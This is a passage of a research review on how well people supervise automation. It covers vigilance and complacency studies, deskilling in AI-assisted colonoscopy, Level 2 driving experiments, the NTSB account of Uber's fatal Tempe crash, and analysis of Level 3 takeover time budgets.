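In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) argued that lapses of attention cause most misses of rare targets. If rarity only changed people's criterion, telling them to concentrate would be pointless. The researchers had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the experimenters asked whether the person had been thinking about the task.

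People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the statistical models included mind wandering, target rarity usually added little to the predictions. Dewis and colleagues concluded that mind wandering explains much, but not all, of the prevalence effect.

The result is less convincing because people who searched for rare targets reported more mind wandering on displays that contained a T, but there was no clear difference on displays without one. They couldn't know whether a display contained a T until they searched it, so boredom should have affected both. Perhaps people judged their attention partly by whether they had just found something, so that someone who spotted a T was more likely to say they had been concentrating than someone who missed it. If so, some of the reported mind wandering was a consequence of missing the target. Measuring attention without asking people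 about it, for example by tracking their eyes, would help to settle this.

### Learned trust

Complacency is hard to distinguish from a sensible decision to check less. If a system rarely fails and people have other work to do, checking it somewhat less is reasonable. To establish complacency, researchers need evidence that people could have caught more failures with little harm to their other work.

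Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, came close to providing it. They gave 24 adults a flight simulation with three simultaneous tasks. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults. When the computer missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press a key.

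For the first group, the computer's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5%) for half of the group and 9 of 16 (56.25%) for the other half. For the second group, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. After the fourth block, the second group caught more than 80% of the faults the computer missed, while the first group stayed far below that.

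Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported an experiment with 40 people, who each completed four 30-minute sessions. After about 20 minutes of automation, people became substantially worse at detecting failures when the automation's reliability was constant. When watching the gauges was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently whether reliability varied or not.

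The most likely explanation for the gap is that people who saw steady performance formed a fixed view of the computer early on and stopped questioning it. Rarity and tiredness don't explain the gap well, because the two groups worked for the same time and, averaged over the levels, faced the same number of failures. The people who caught more failures in the 1992 experiment also did about as well as the others at tracking and fuel management, so they hadn't obviously neglected those tasks. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the people who had seen steady performance improved but didn't catch up.

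Robert Molloy and Parasuraman later tested people in 30-minute sessions with only one failure, which is closer to supervising a reliable system. When people had other tasks to do, fewer noticed the failure if it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

Other researchers have found that people adjust their checking to how well a system performs. In a meta-analysis in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) found that as an automated aid's advice became more reliable, people more often accepted it without checking and looked less at the underlying evidence. In Schuler's own experiments, people gave up some accuracy in detecting threats to spend more attention on a second task, apparently to improve their total score. Someone paid for the total score has good reason to do this, though a supervisor who saw only the missed threats might call it complacency.

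### Experiments in which reliability hardly mattered

In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) found that detection of failures stayed mostly the same at reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%, rather than falling steadily as reliability rose. Their 96 participants monitored several automated displays at once, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally between the displays. A higher workload made detection worse. Participants also failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, presumably because a false alarm draws attention to itself.

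The 1992 flight simulation had a similar result. Among people whose automation had constant reliability, those who faced two faults per block that the automation missed did no better or worse than those who faced seven. If the groups were of equal size, each of these subgroups had only six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, and the study with 96 people is stronger evidence.

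Foroughi and colleagues suggest that people formed one level of trust for the whole set of displays. Under the ideal-reviewer formula, this could lead them to catch the same share of failures on every display. With a sensitivity of 2, and misses and false alarms weighted equally, a reviewer who used a separate criterion for each display would catch 72% of failures on the 70% reliable display, 55% on the 85% display and 32% on the 95% display. A reviewer who used one criterion, suited to the average error rate of about 17%, would catch 58% on all three. The sensitivity is invented, and the calculation assumes that each display presents the same number of items. Someone who supervises a reliable agent alongside two unreliable ones may therefore watch the reliable one more closely than they would if it were alone, and the other two less closely than they should.

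The players in the baggage game did seem to adjust to how often individual items appeared, but they had much more chance to learn this across millions of searches. Participants in a short experiment may not have time to work out that one display is better than another.

The experiments also shared features that limit what we can infer about very reliable systems. Failures were frequent. Even with the best computer in the flight simulation, the person had 12 faults an hour to catch, and the best of Foroughi's displays was wrong one time in 20. Most of the rare-target experiments that Caruso and colleagues analysed used a target prevalence of 2% to 5%. Participants had little at stake, and they worked for hours at most, so they could not develop the trust that comes from months without a serious failure.

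A company can therefore infer little about the catch rate at 99.99% reliability from one that stays flat between 70% and 95%. A closer comparison is the baggage game, where players missed nearly three quarters of the items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A company whose system errs once in 10,000 actions should expect a lower catch rate than most laboratory studies report, but these experiments don't show how much lower.

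### Losing the skill to find errors

Bainbridge expected operators to lose skills they no longer used. A recent test of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined what happened when doctors who had begun using such a system worked without it.

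A study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI by the same 19 experienced doctors. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). We can't calculate the doctors' catch rate, the share of all adenomas present that they found, because nobody knows how many they missed.

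The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But the study was observational, so other differences between the two periods could have contributed. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy stayed the same, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

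Lack of practice seems unlikely to explain such a fast decline, because the doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience and nearly half of the later colonoscopies in the study were still done without AI. They may have got used to waiting for the system to mark a growth and searched less thoroughly when it was off. That would be closer to complacency carried over from AI-assisted colonoscopies than to a loss of skill.

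In a 2025 letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argued that doctors might be shifting their effort to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They considered this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommended regular practice with it switched off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, and that controlled trials should test whether the effect is real.

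A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before this period and 27.2% after it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this increase disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors. The three with the lowest rates at the start had performed few of the final colonoscopies. For the experienced doctors, the results are still consistent with a drop to about 23%.

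Both results can be right. The Polish doctors alternated between working with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it before the final measurement. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, those who switch between working with and without it are most at risk, and a retest weeks after they stop using it would miss the problem.

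### Telling the causes apart

A company can distinguish the causes by changing one condition at a time and measuring what share of planted errors reviewers catch. The last column of the table lists remedies for each cause.

| Cause | What points to it | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | The catch rate falls during a session and recovers after a break | Shorter sessions and more breaks |
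| Prevalence effect | When errors are rarer, q and f both fall, even in rested people | Clearer evidence, a higher price on misses, or more frequent targets |
| Complacency | People inspect less after a run of good performance, and more after a visible failure or when they have no other task | Showing people the system's failures and reducing competing work |
| Loss of skill | People miss errors even when rested, warned and given plenty of time, and do worse than they once did on similar cases | Regular practice without the system |

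Several causes can act at once, and it may not be possible to tell them apart from a log of refusals. For example, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 might at first catch 84% of errors and wrongly refuse 16% of sound commands. A few months later, the reviewer wrongly refuses only 8%. If the reviewer still reads every command but now needs stronger evidence before refusing one, the catch rate has fallen to 72%. If the reviewer reads half the commands and approves the rest unread, it has fallen to 42%.

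The stricter reviewer may be making a reasonable choice, given how few commands are bad, and telling this person to concentrate would probably do little. If a catch rate of 72% is too low, the company has to make misses count for more or make bad commands easier to recognise. The reviewer who skips half the commands has an attention problem. Shorter sessions or fewer prompts could help, but clearer prompts wouldn't help with commands this reviewer doesn't read.

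## Judging whether a person can supervise continuously

Level 2 driving is a demanding test of continuous supervision, because the driver may have only a few seconds to notice and correct a mistake by the car, perhaps after months without one.

Many studies show that people are bad at supervising continuously, but few show that greater reliability is the reason. Comparing automated with manual driving shows the effect of automation, and comparing the end of a drive with its beginning shows the effect of time. To isolate the effect of reliability, a study would have to give similar drivers the same role, drive length and final hazard, and vary only how often the car had failed before that hazard.

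### Hazards missed over a 40-minute drive

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had people supervise a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. They watched for cars stopped at junctions with their front ends sticking into the lane, a hazard the automation could not detect. As the drive went on, the drivers detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly. They detected 30% fewer at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018). They also found the task demanding and stressful, although they only had to watch.

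The same researchers then tested 60 students to find out whether drivers miss hazards because they have too little to do or too much. Some students passed a stopped car every two seconds and others every four, and about one car in 19 was dangerous. The students who passed a car every two seconds detected a smaller share of the dangerous ones, which suggests that the watching itself wore them out. Detection declined over time, mostly after the first ten minutes. The students also raised fewer false alarms, so part of the decline came from being less willing to call a car dangerous, but they also became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones.

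These students encountered 32 or 64 dangerous cars in 40 minutes, each visible for a third of a second. Someone driving a good Level 2 car encounters far fewer hazards that the car can't handle, and usually has longer to see them. The experiments are good evidence that time and pace weaken detection. But every student's car failed at the same rate, so the results can't show what happens when failures become rarer.

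They also had no group that drove manually. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared manual drivers with people who supervised the automation with their hands off the wheel in a simulator. The supervisors began to brake or steer later and came closer to a collision, while most manual drivers acted before a hazard had fully developed. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* summarises earlier studies that suggest one likely reason: drivers in hands-off automation spread their gaze more widely and glanced less often at the areas that matter for safety. This is an effect of automation, and it could appear even in a car that fails often.

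### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still hit it

Drivers can also look at a hazard and fail to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 Volvo employees. Each participant supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for half an hour while following another car at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved around an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, leaving the participant about three seconds to avoid it.

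| Experiment | Drivers | Preparation | Reminders | What happened at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Brief instruction to supervise | None | The car braked by itself; six drivers steered, only one of them before it braked |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual on the driver's duties and the car's limits | To watch the road | Five hit it |
| 3, first half | 30 | Classroom training, including obstacles the car would not detect | To watch the road | Seven hit it |
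| 3, second half | 30 | The same training | To watch the road and hold the wheel | Nine hit it |

Drivers supervised poorly without reminders. In the first experiment, which had none, all 30 drivers looked away from the road for more than two seconds at least once, and 11 did so for more than eight seconds. One driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. In the second experiment, drivers received reminders and fuller instructions, and none looked away for more than eight seconds.

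Yet 21 of the 76 people who had to avoid the obstacle themselves hit it (28%, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 38%). Most of those who crashed said they had trusted the car or had realised too late that they needed to act. One recalled, "At first I thought, no it might handle this". On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who didn't crash. Both groups gave these ratings after the event, though, and some of those who crashed may have exaggerated their trust to explain why they had done nothing.

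Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers need to understand that they must act, as well as look at the road and hold the wheel. The best evidence comes from the second experiment, where all five people who crashed kept their eyes on the road for the last five seconds. The third experiment is less clear, because 38% of the people who crashed looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. All of them had a chance to see it, but ordinary inattention may have contributed to some of the crashes.

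The experiments also can't show that holding the wheel is useless. Seven of the nine people who crashed in the hands-on group had their hands on the wheel, so holding it is not enough to prevent a crash. But with only 30 people in each half of the third experiment, the results are consistent with anything from 16 percentage points fewer crashes in the hands-on group to 29 points more. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) also found that about a third of drivers crashed whether or not they had to hold the wheel. That experiment came from the same research programme and may include some of the same drivers, so its result may not be independent.

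The test track may have made people more careful than usual, because they knew researchers were observing them, or less careful, because the obstacles were soft and a safety driver sat in the car. Two of the five people who crashed in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene.

Nobody drove a less reliable car for comparison, but one event hints at how an earlier failure might affect drivers. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers didn't correct it. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag, so the drift hadn't made everyone cautious. But the car returned to its lane by itself if the driver did nothing, so drivers may have learned that it corrects its own mistakes.

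### Test drivers' reaction times

California requires companies to report when their self-driving test cars disengage, meaning that the automation hands over control or the driver takes it. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) analysed reports covering about 460,000 miles between September 2014 and November 2015. Google and Mercedes-Benz gave drivers' exact reaction times for 652 system failures. The average was 0.83 seconds at Google and 0.84 at Mercedes-Benz.

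The companies timed the drivers from the moment the car alerted them, so a driver who had been daydreaming until the alarm sounded could record an excellent time. The figures measure how quickly trained drivers respond to an alert, not whether they would notice a failure without one. Some reactions were also slower than the averages suggest, especially at Mercedes-Benz, where the standard deviation was 0.90 seconds.

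Reaction times rose slightly as each company's total mileage grew. The correlation was 0.122 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.161 for Google, and Dixit and colleagues attribute the rise to growing trust. However, mileage accounts for only 1.5% and 2.6% of the variation in reaction times. The mileage was also a company total, so it doesn't show how much experience each driver had. Software, roads and staff could all have changed over the same months.

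Google's cars disengaged about 1.1 times per 1,000 miles and Mercedes-Benz's about 980 times, yet their drivers reacted equally fast on average. This is a reason to doubt that reliability had a large effect on these reactions. However, the comparison is imperfect because the companies tested different cars and employed different drivers, and it doesn't cover failures without an alert.

Google's reports contain better evidence of unprompted supervision. Its drivers took over for safety reasons on their own initiative 69 times, and Google concluded from simulations that 13 of those cases would otherwise have ended in a collision. This method is a good way to estimate how much harm interventions prevent, but it can't measure the share of errors that drivers catch, because it leaves out the errors they missed.

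### What the car and the operator did in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber wanted the car to drive itself along mapped routes, but during testing an operator sat behind the wheel and had much the same job as a Level 2 driver.

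| Seconds before impact | The car's automated system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Had not detected the pedestrian | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and unknown object, and predicted no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision, but held back from braking for one second and gave no alert | Still looking down |
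| About 1 | Still holding back | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator steered | Steered left at 39 mph |

The system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified the woman, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road.

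Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If the system still could not prevent the collision after the delay, it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber relied on the operator to handle such emergencies, but the car did not alert her that one had begun.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent nearly 11 (34%) looking down towards where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. On an earlier lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the road where the crash later happened.

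She could respond to an alert. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded one and disengaged, and she took control three seconds later. Failures like this one may even have made her supervision worse by giving her reason to expect a warning. She had completed the route 73 times with the automation on, so she had plenty of time to form a habit of relying on warnings.

### What Uber had removed or failed to monitor

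Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its automated system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its emergency braking, which would have started 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research group's track test also found that a standard Volvo could avoid such a crash or greatly reduce its speed.

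In autumn 2017, Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one. Before that, the person in the passenger seat recorded unusual events on a laptop while the driver watched the road. Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The change removed a second person who could help spot hazards and who would have noticed a driver watching television.

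Every car had a camera facing the operator, but Uber seldom checked the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phone use, then retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

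### How the NTSB assigned causes

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed by assessing safety risks poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively and doing too little to guard against their complacency, and it attributed all three failings to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB's role does not include assigning legal blame.

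The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", but we can't tell from one crash how much of it came from trust in the car. She chose to stream a show, and some people might do that in any dull job. The 18 earlier violations are better evidence of a wider problem at Uber, especially since Uber found them with so few checks.

In *Death By Uber 3*, Green disputes whether an attentive operator would have prevented the crash. The NTSB calculated that the car left a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from the pedestrian, and that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. Green argues that investigators should not judge a supervisor by an ordinary driver's reactions. In a simulator experiment he cites, manual drivers took about 0.9 seconds to respond to a vehicle coming from the side, while people supervising automation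 took about 2.4 seconds. By these figures, even a supervisor who was watching the road would have braked about half a second too late.

However, the operator probably had more than 1.9 seconds. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the time the car needed to stop from the time to impact, but a car braking to a halt covers only half the distance it would cover in the same time at a steady speed. At 44 mph, with the grip police measured on that road, the car needed about 70 feet to stop. That left 173 feet, or about 2.7 seconds, before the operator had to brake.

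Slowing the car without stopping it would also have given the pedestrian time to walk clear. An operator who reacted 2.4 seconds after the bend would have braked 1.5 seconds before impact, slightly earlier than Volvo's emergency braking did in the simulations. Green is right that supervisors react more slowly than drivers, but a supervisor who was watching and braked hard would still have had a good chance of preventing the death.

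When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and monitored operators' attention in real time. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and limited the cars to 25 mph. The braking changes are the most dependable because they work even when the operators aren't paying attention.

### Tesla drivers who appeared to stay attentive

Fridman, Brown and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). They recorded Tesla owners in everyday driving and examined 18,928 disengagements of Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. The owners used Autopilot for about 35% of their miles, yet generally seemed ready to take over when a situation became difficult.

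This evidence comes from ordinary journeys on real roads, unlike the evidence from most experiments. But the researchers started from disengagements, so they left out, as Google did, any error that a driver missed without crashing. The owners were also early adopters who knew that cameras were recording them. Autopilot's limits were still fairly obvious, so the owners had regular reminders to pay attention, and their behaviour may not predict how people supervise a car that seldom needs help.

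Other MIT researchers (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) compared where Tesla drivers looked just before and just after they switched from Autopilot to manual driving. The drivers looked at the road less while Autopilot was on. Both findings can be true, since a driver may look away more often and still catch most slowly developing problems.

### What eye and hand monitoring can establish

Car makers use driver monitoring to check that people are still supervising. The simplest systems measure force on the steering wheel, which is a poor guide to attention. A driver could keep nudging the wheel while watching a film. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one Tesla user described forgetting to nudge the wheel while listening to music or on a phone call, until the car beeped and switched the automation off. Another said it was hard to prove that their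 hands were on the wheel without accidentally disengaging Autopilot.

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is better because it can detect someone who is asleep or looking at a phone. In the Tempe car, an alarm that sounded whenever the operator looked down for more than three seconds would have gone off many times before the crash. But eye tracking shows only where a person is looking. In Victor and colleagues' second experiment, the five people who stared at the road and hit the rubbish bag would have passed any eye-tracking check.

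Monitoring is therefore useful for finding drivers who certainly aren't supervising, but it can't confirm that the others are. A car maker could test whether drivers understand their role by confronting them on a closed track with a hazard the car won't handle and recording whether they act in time. Asking them beforehand whether they understand it would be a poor substitute. Most people in Victor and colleagues' third experiment had attended a class on the car's limits, and more than a quarter still crashed.

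In April 2024, the US regulator NHTSA finished an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that had identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle, although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's measures for keeping drivers engaged were too weak for a system that people could use so freely. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars to add stronger controls, and NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether these worked. The 211 crashes are strong evidence that drivers fail to supervise continuously, but they don't show how often, because nobody counted the errors that drivers caught.

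Victor and colleagues suggest that car makers should either build automation that doesn't depend on the driver or make the driver share control all the time. De Winter and colleagues at Delft University of Technology have tested a version of the second idea with 91 people in a simulator. The person drives, an eye tracker watches for distraction, and the automation steps in only when needed. The computer, which doesn't get bored, does the continuous watching.

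### Experiments that come closer to isolating reliability

The most direct evidence that reliability affects how well people supervise is a simulator experiment by Fu, Johns and colleagues (2020), which Green describes. Drivers supervised a car that was supposed to brake for pedestrians crossing the road. When the car missed some pedestrians, the drivers stayed alert, braked quickly and avoided collisions. But when it braked for every pedestrian except the last, most drivers hit that pedestrian.

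This is close to the comparison missing from the other driving studies, because the task stayed the same while the car's record changed. But if the perfect drives came second, as Green's account suggests, the drivers may also have been tired by then, which would weaken the comparison. The study also compares a car that sometimes fails with one that has never failed, whereas a company deciding whether to halve an already low error rate would need to know what happens in between.

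People can supervise poorly even when automation fails often. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) reports two simulator experiments, with 24 and 27 people, in which drivers had to intervene about once every three minutes. The drivers responded quickly to conspicuous events, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. But they often failed to react when the automation switched off while the car was moving slowly, for example as it rolled towards a red light. They also had a second task, which may have made these failures easier to miss. A car maker can't assume that drivers who handle obvious failures well will also notice subtle ones.

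A better experiment would randomly assign drivers to cars that fail often, occasionally or never during an hour's drive, then expose every driver to the same unannounced hazard. The experiment would have to be large, because each driver can be surprised only once. If 28% of drivers crashed after an hour without failures, as in Victor and colleagues' experiments, researchers would need about 130 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that more frequent failures had halved the crash rate. Even then, an hour is much shorter than the months over which owners learn to trust their cars.

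## Giving the person enough time to take over

A Level 3 car lets its driver stop watching the road but may need them to take over within seconds. Its designers have to choose a warning time long enough for someone who was doing something else.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a driver is playing a game on a tablet when the car sounds a takeover request because a crashed vehicle blocks the lane. The driver has to:

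1. notice the request
2. look up at the road
3. understand the scene, including any cars coming up from behind
4. choose between braking and changing lanes
5. brake or steer
6. regain steady control of the car.

These steps overlap, and a driver's hands can reach the wheel well before the driver understands the scene. *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, 2020) reports experiments on how long that understanding takes. In one, 34 people watched traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds and then reconstructed where the cars had been. They judged the number of cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds. In another, 32 people watched clips that sometimes showed a car ahead slowing to a stop. With nine seconds to watch such a hazard, they chose the right response only 75% of the time.

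Drivers don't always need such complete knowledge of the traffic around them. Someone can brake for a stopped car without knowing how many others are nearby, though changing lanes safely requires knowing what is in the next lane. However, Lu's participants were already looking at the screen when the clip began, while a driver using a tablet first has to look up.

Researchers disagree about when a takeover is complete. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. Some studies consider the takeover complete when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Others wait for the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

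A driver's first touch of the wheel is a poor measure of readiness because reaching for it is largely a reflex. Liang and colleagues cite experiments in which the time people took to get their hands and feet ready hardly differed between scenarios, so that time can't show which scenarios are hard. A deliberate input is better evidence of readiness, but the driver may still choose the wrong input. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes a study in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing else to prevent a collision.

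### What drivers did with two more seconds

In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) compared giving drivers five and seven seconds to take over in a BMW simulator. The car drove itself at 120 km/h while participants did a visual search task on a screen. The researchers had told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it asked for help. After about 14 minutes, the takeover request sounded as the car ahead swerved and revealed an accident. Other participants drove the same route manually and met the same accident without a warning sound.

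| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed after automation | 15 | 13 |
| Average time to first braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Average time to first steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration after automation | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given seven seconds to take over checked their mirrors and blind spots more often, and relied less on the brake, than drivers given five. Three of the drivers given five seconds made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. The drivers who braked used about half of the extra two seconds before touching the pedal and had the other half to carry out the manoeuvre.

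The groups were small, and the difference in peak acceleration between the two time budgets could easily be due to chance. The difference between people coming out of automation and manual drivers was clearer. Even with seven seconds, the former manoeuvred about three times as violently. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so some of these takeovers could have ended in a crash if a car had been in the blind spot.

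*Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a Delft University of Technology dissertation (Liang, 2026), reports that seven seconds nevertheless became a common choice in later experiments. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten seconds to take over. Gold and colleagues' results only weakly support treating seven seconds as enough, because it was the longer of the two budgets they tested and drivers still performed worse than they would have driving by hand.

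### Why takeover time grows with the budget

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest summary of the evidence. It covers 129 studies with 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds overall. When studies gave people either less or more time to take over, people took 1.35 seconds longer on average when they had more.

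Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast people can respond from how fast they want to. Someone with time to spare may check the mirrors or adjust the seat before taking the wheel, so a slow takeover can be a careful one. A fast takeover may mean only that the situation was urgent.

Part of the pattern may also come from how researchers calculate the averages. In a study with a five-second budget before a collision, nobody can record a takeover time of eight seconds. Zhang and colleagues note that studies left out people who never responded, which makes the reported averages too low. This omission probably matters most when the budget is short.

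People can take far longer when nothing is urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people in a simulator read a newspaper or monitor the system, then take over at their own pace. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds at 70 mph, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. The slowest driver could presumably have taken over faster in an emergency. But drivers don't need to rush when a car hands over at a planned motorway exit, so its designers should allow for the slow end of this range.

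Zhang and colleagues also found that people responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request. Holding a device such as a tablet slowed their response by 1.33 seconds.

Practice also helped: people took over about a second faster the second time than the first. A car that rarely needs help gives its driver little practice, which is one way reliability could slow takeovers. But the studies measured practice over one or two sessions, so they don't show how much of the benefit lasts after months without a takeover request.

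A time budget can also be too long. If the car issues a takeover request before the driver can see any problem, the driver may mistake it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve as the budget rises above what the driver needs, then get worse if it becomes unnecessarily long. Their review gives no general figure for the best budget.

One proposal is for the car to predict how long the driver will need to take over and add a buffer. A driver holding a tablet would then get an earlier request than one watching the road. The buffer would have to cover errors in the prediction, since underestimating someone's takeover time is more dangerous than overestimating it. Liang's dissertation limits the idea to situations the car can foresee, such as road works, severe weather or the end of a motorway. When an obstacle suddenly enters the lane, the car has no extra time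 to give the driver and needs to respond automatically.

### Why the mean is the wrong design figure

Whether a car crashes depends on how long its particular driver takes to take over, so designers need to know how long slow drivers take. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that Eriksson and Stanton's team advised designers to look at the range of takeover times as well as the average.

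The difference is large because takeover times have a long right tail: most people respond within a few seconds, but some take much longer. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a normal distribution, has this shape. In studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was 1.123 times the median. Combined with their overall mean of 2.72 seconds, this gives a median of m = 2.42 seconds and a spread of σ = √(2 ln 1.123) = 0.48. The share of drivers who have not braked or steered t seconds after the request is then

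1 − Φ((ln t − ln m)/σ),

where Φ is again the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value.

If the time budget equalled the mean takeover time, 40% of drivers would still not have acted when it ran out. The table shows longer budgets and also counts drivers who began to act with less than two seconds left, because someone who touches the brake just before impact has not really taken over. The lower rows add Zhang and colleagues' 1.33 seconds for holding a device and keep σ the same.

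| Driver | Outcome | 5 s budget | 7 s budget | 10 s budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 2.72 s | No braking or steering in time | 6.6% | 1.4% | 0.16% |
| Mean of 2.72 s | Less than 2 s left to act, or none | 33% | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Mean of 4.05 s, holding a device | No braking or steering in time | 25% | 8.4% | 1.7% |
| Mean of 4.05 s, holding a device | Less than 2 s left to act, or none | 65% | 25% | 4.9% |

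To leave only one average driver in 1,000 without control, the car would have to give 10.7 seconds, nearly four times the mean.

These figures illustrate the effect of the tail and are not forecasts. The five-second column is probably too pessimistic, because people hurry when time is short. Gold and colleagues' five-second group began braking after 2.06 seconds, with a standard deviation of only 0.34. The ten-second column is probably too optimistic, because it leaves out people who don't respond at all. If one driver in 100 is asleep and doesn't wake, the share without control after ten seconds rises from 0.16% to about 1.2%. A few more seconds would hardly reduce that share, and only a car that can stop safely by itself would protect the sleeping driver.

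Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to set a safe time limit for takeovers, partly because rare extreme delays may cause the accidents. Nearly all of their studies also used simulators, where a slow driver risks nothing, so times in real cars may be quite different. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers from four companies' road tests, which took about 1.14 seconds on average, but these were test vehicles, and ordinary owners may be slower.

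### How long steady control takes

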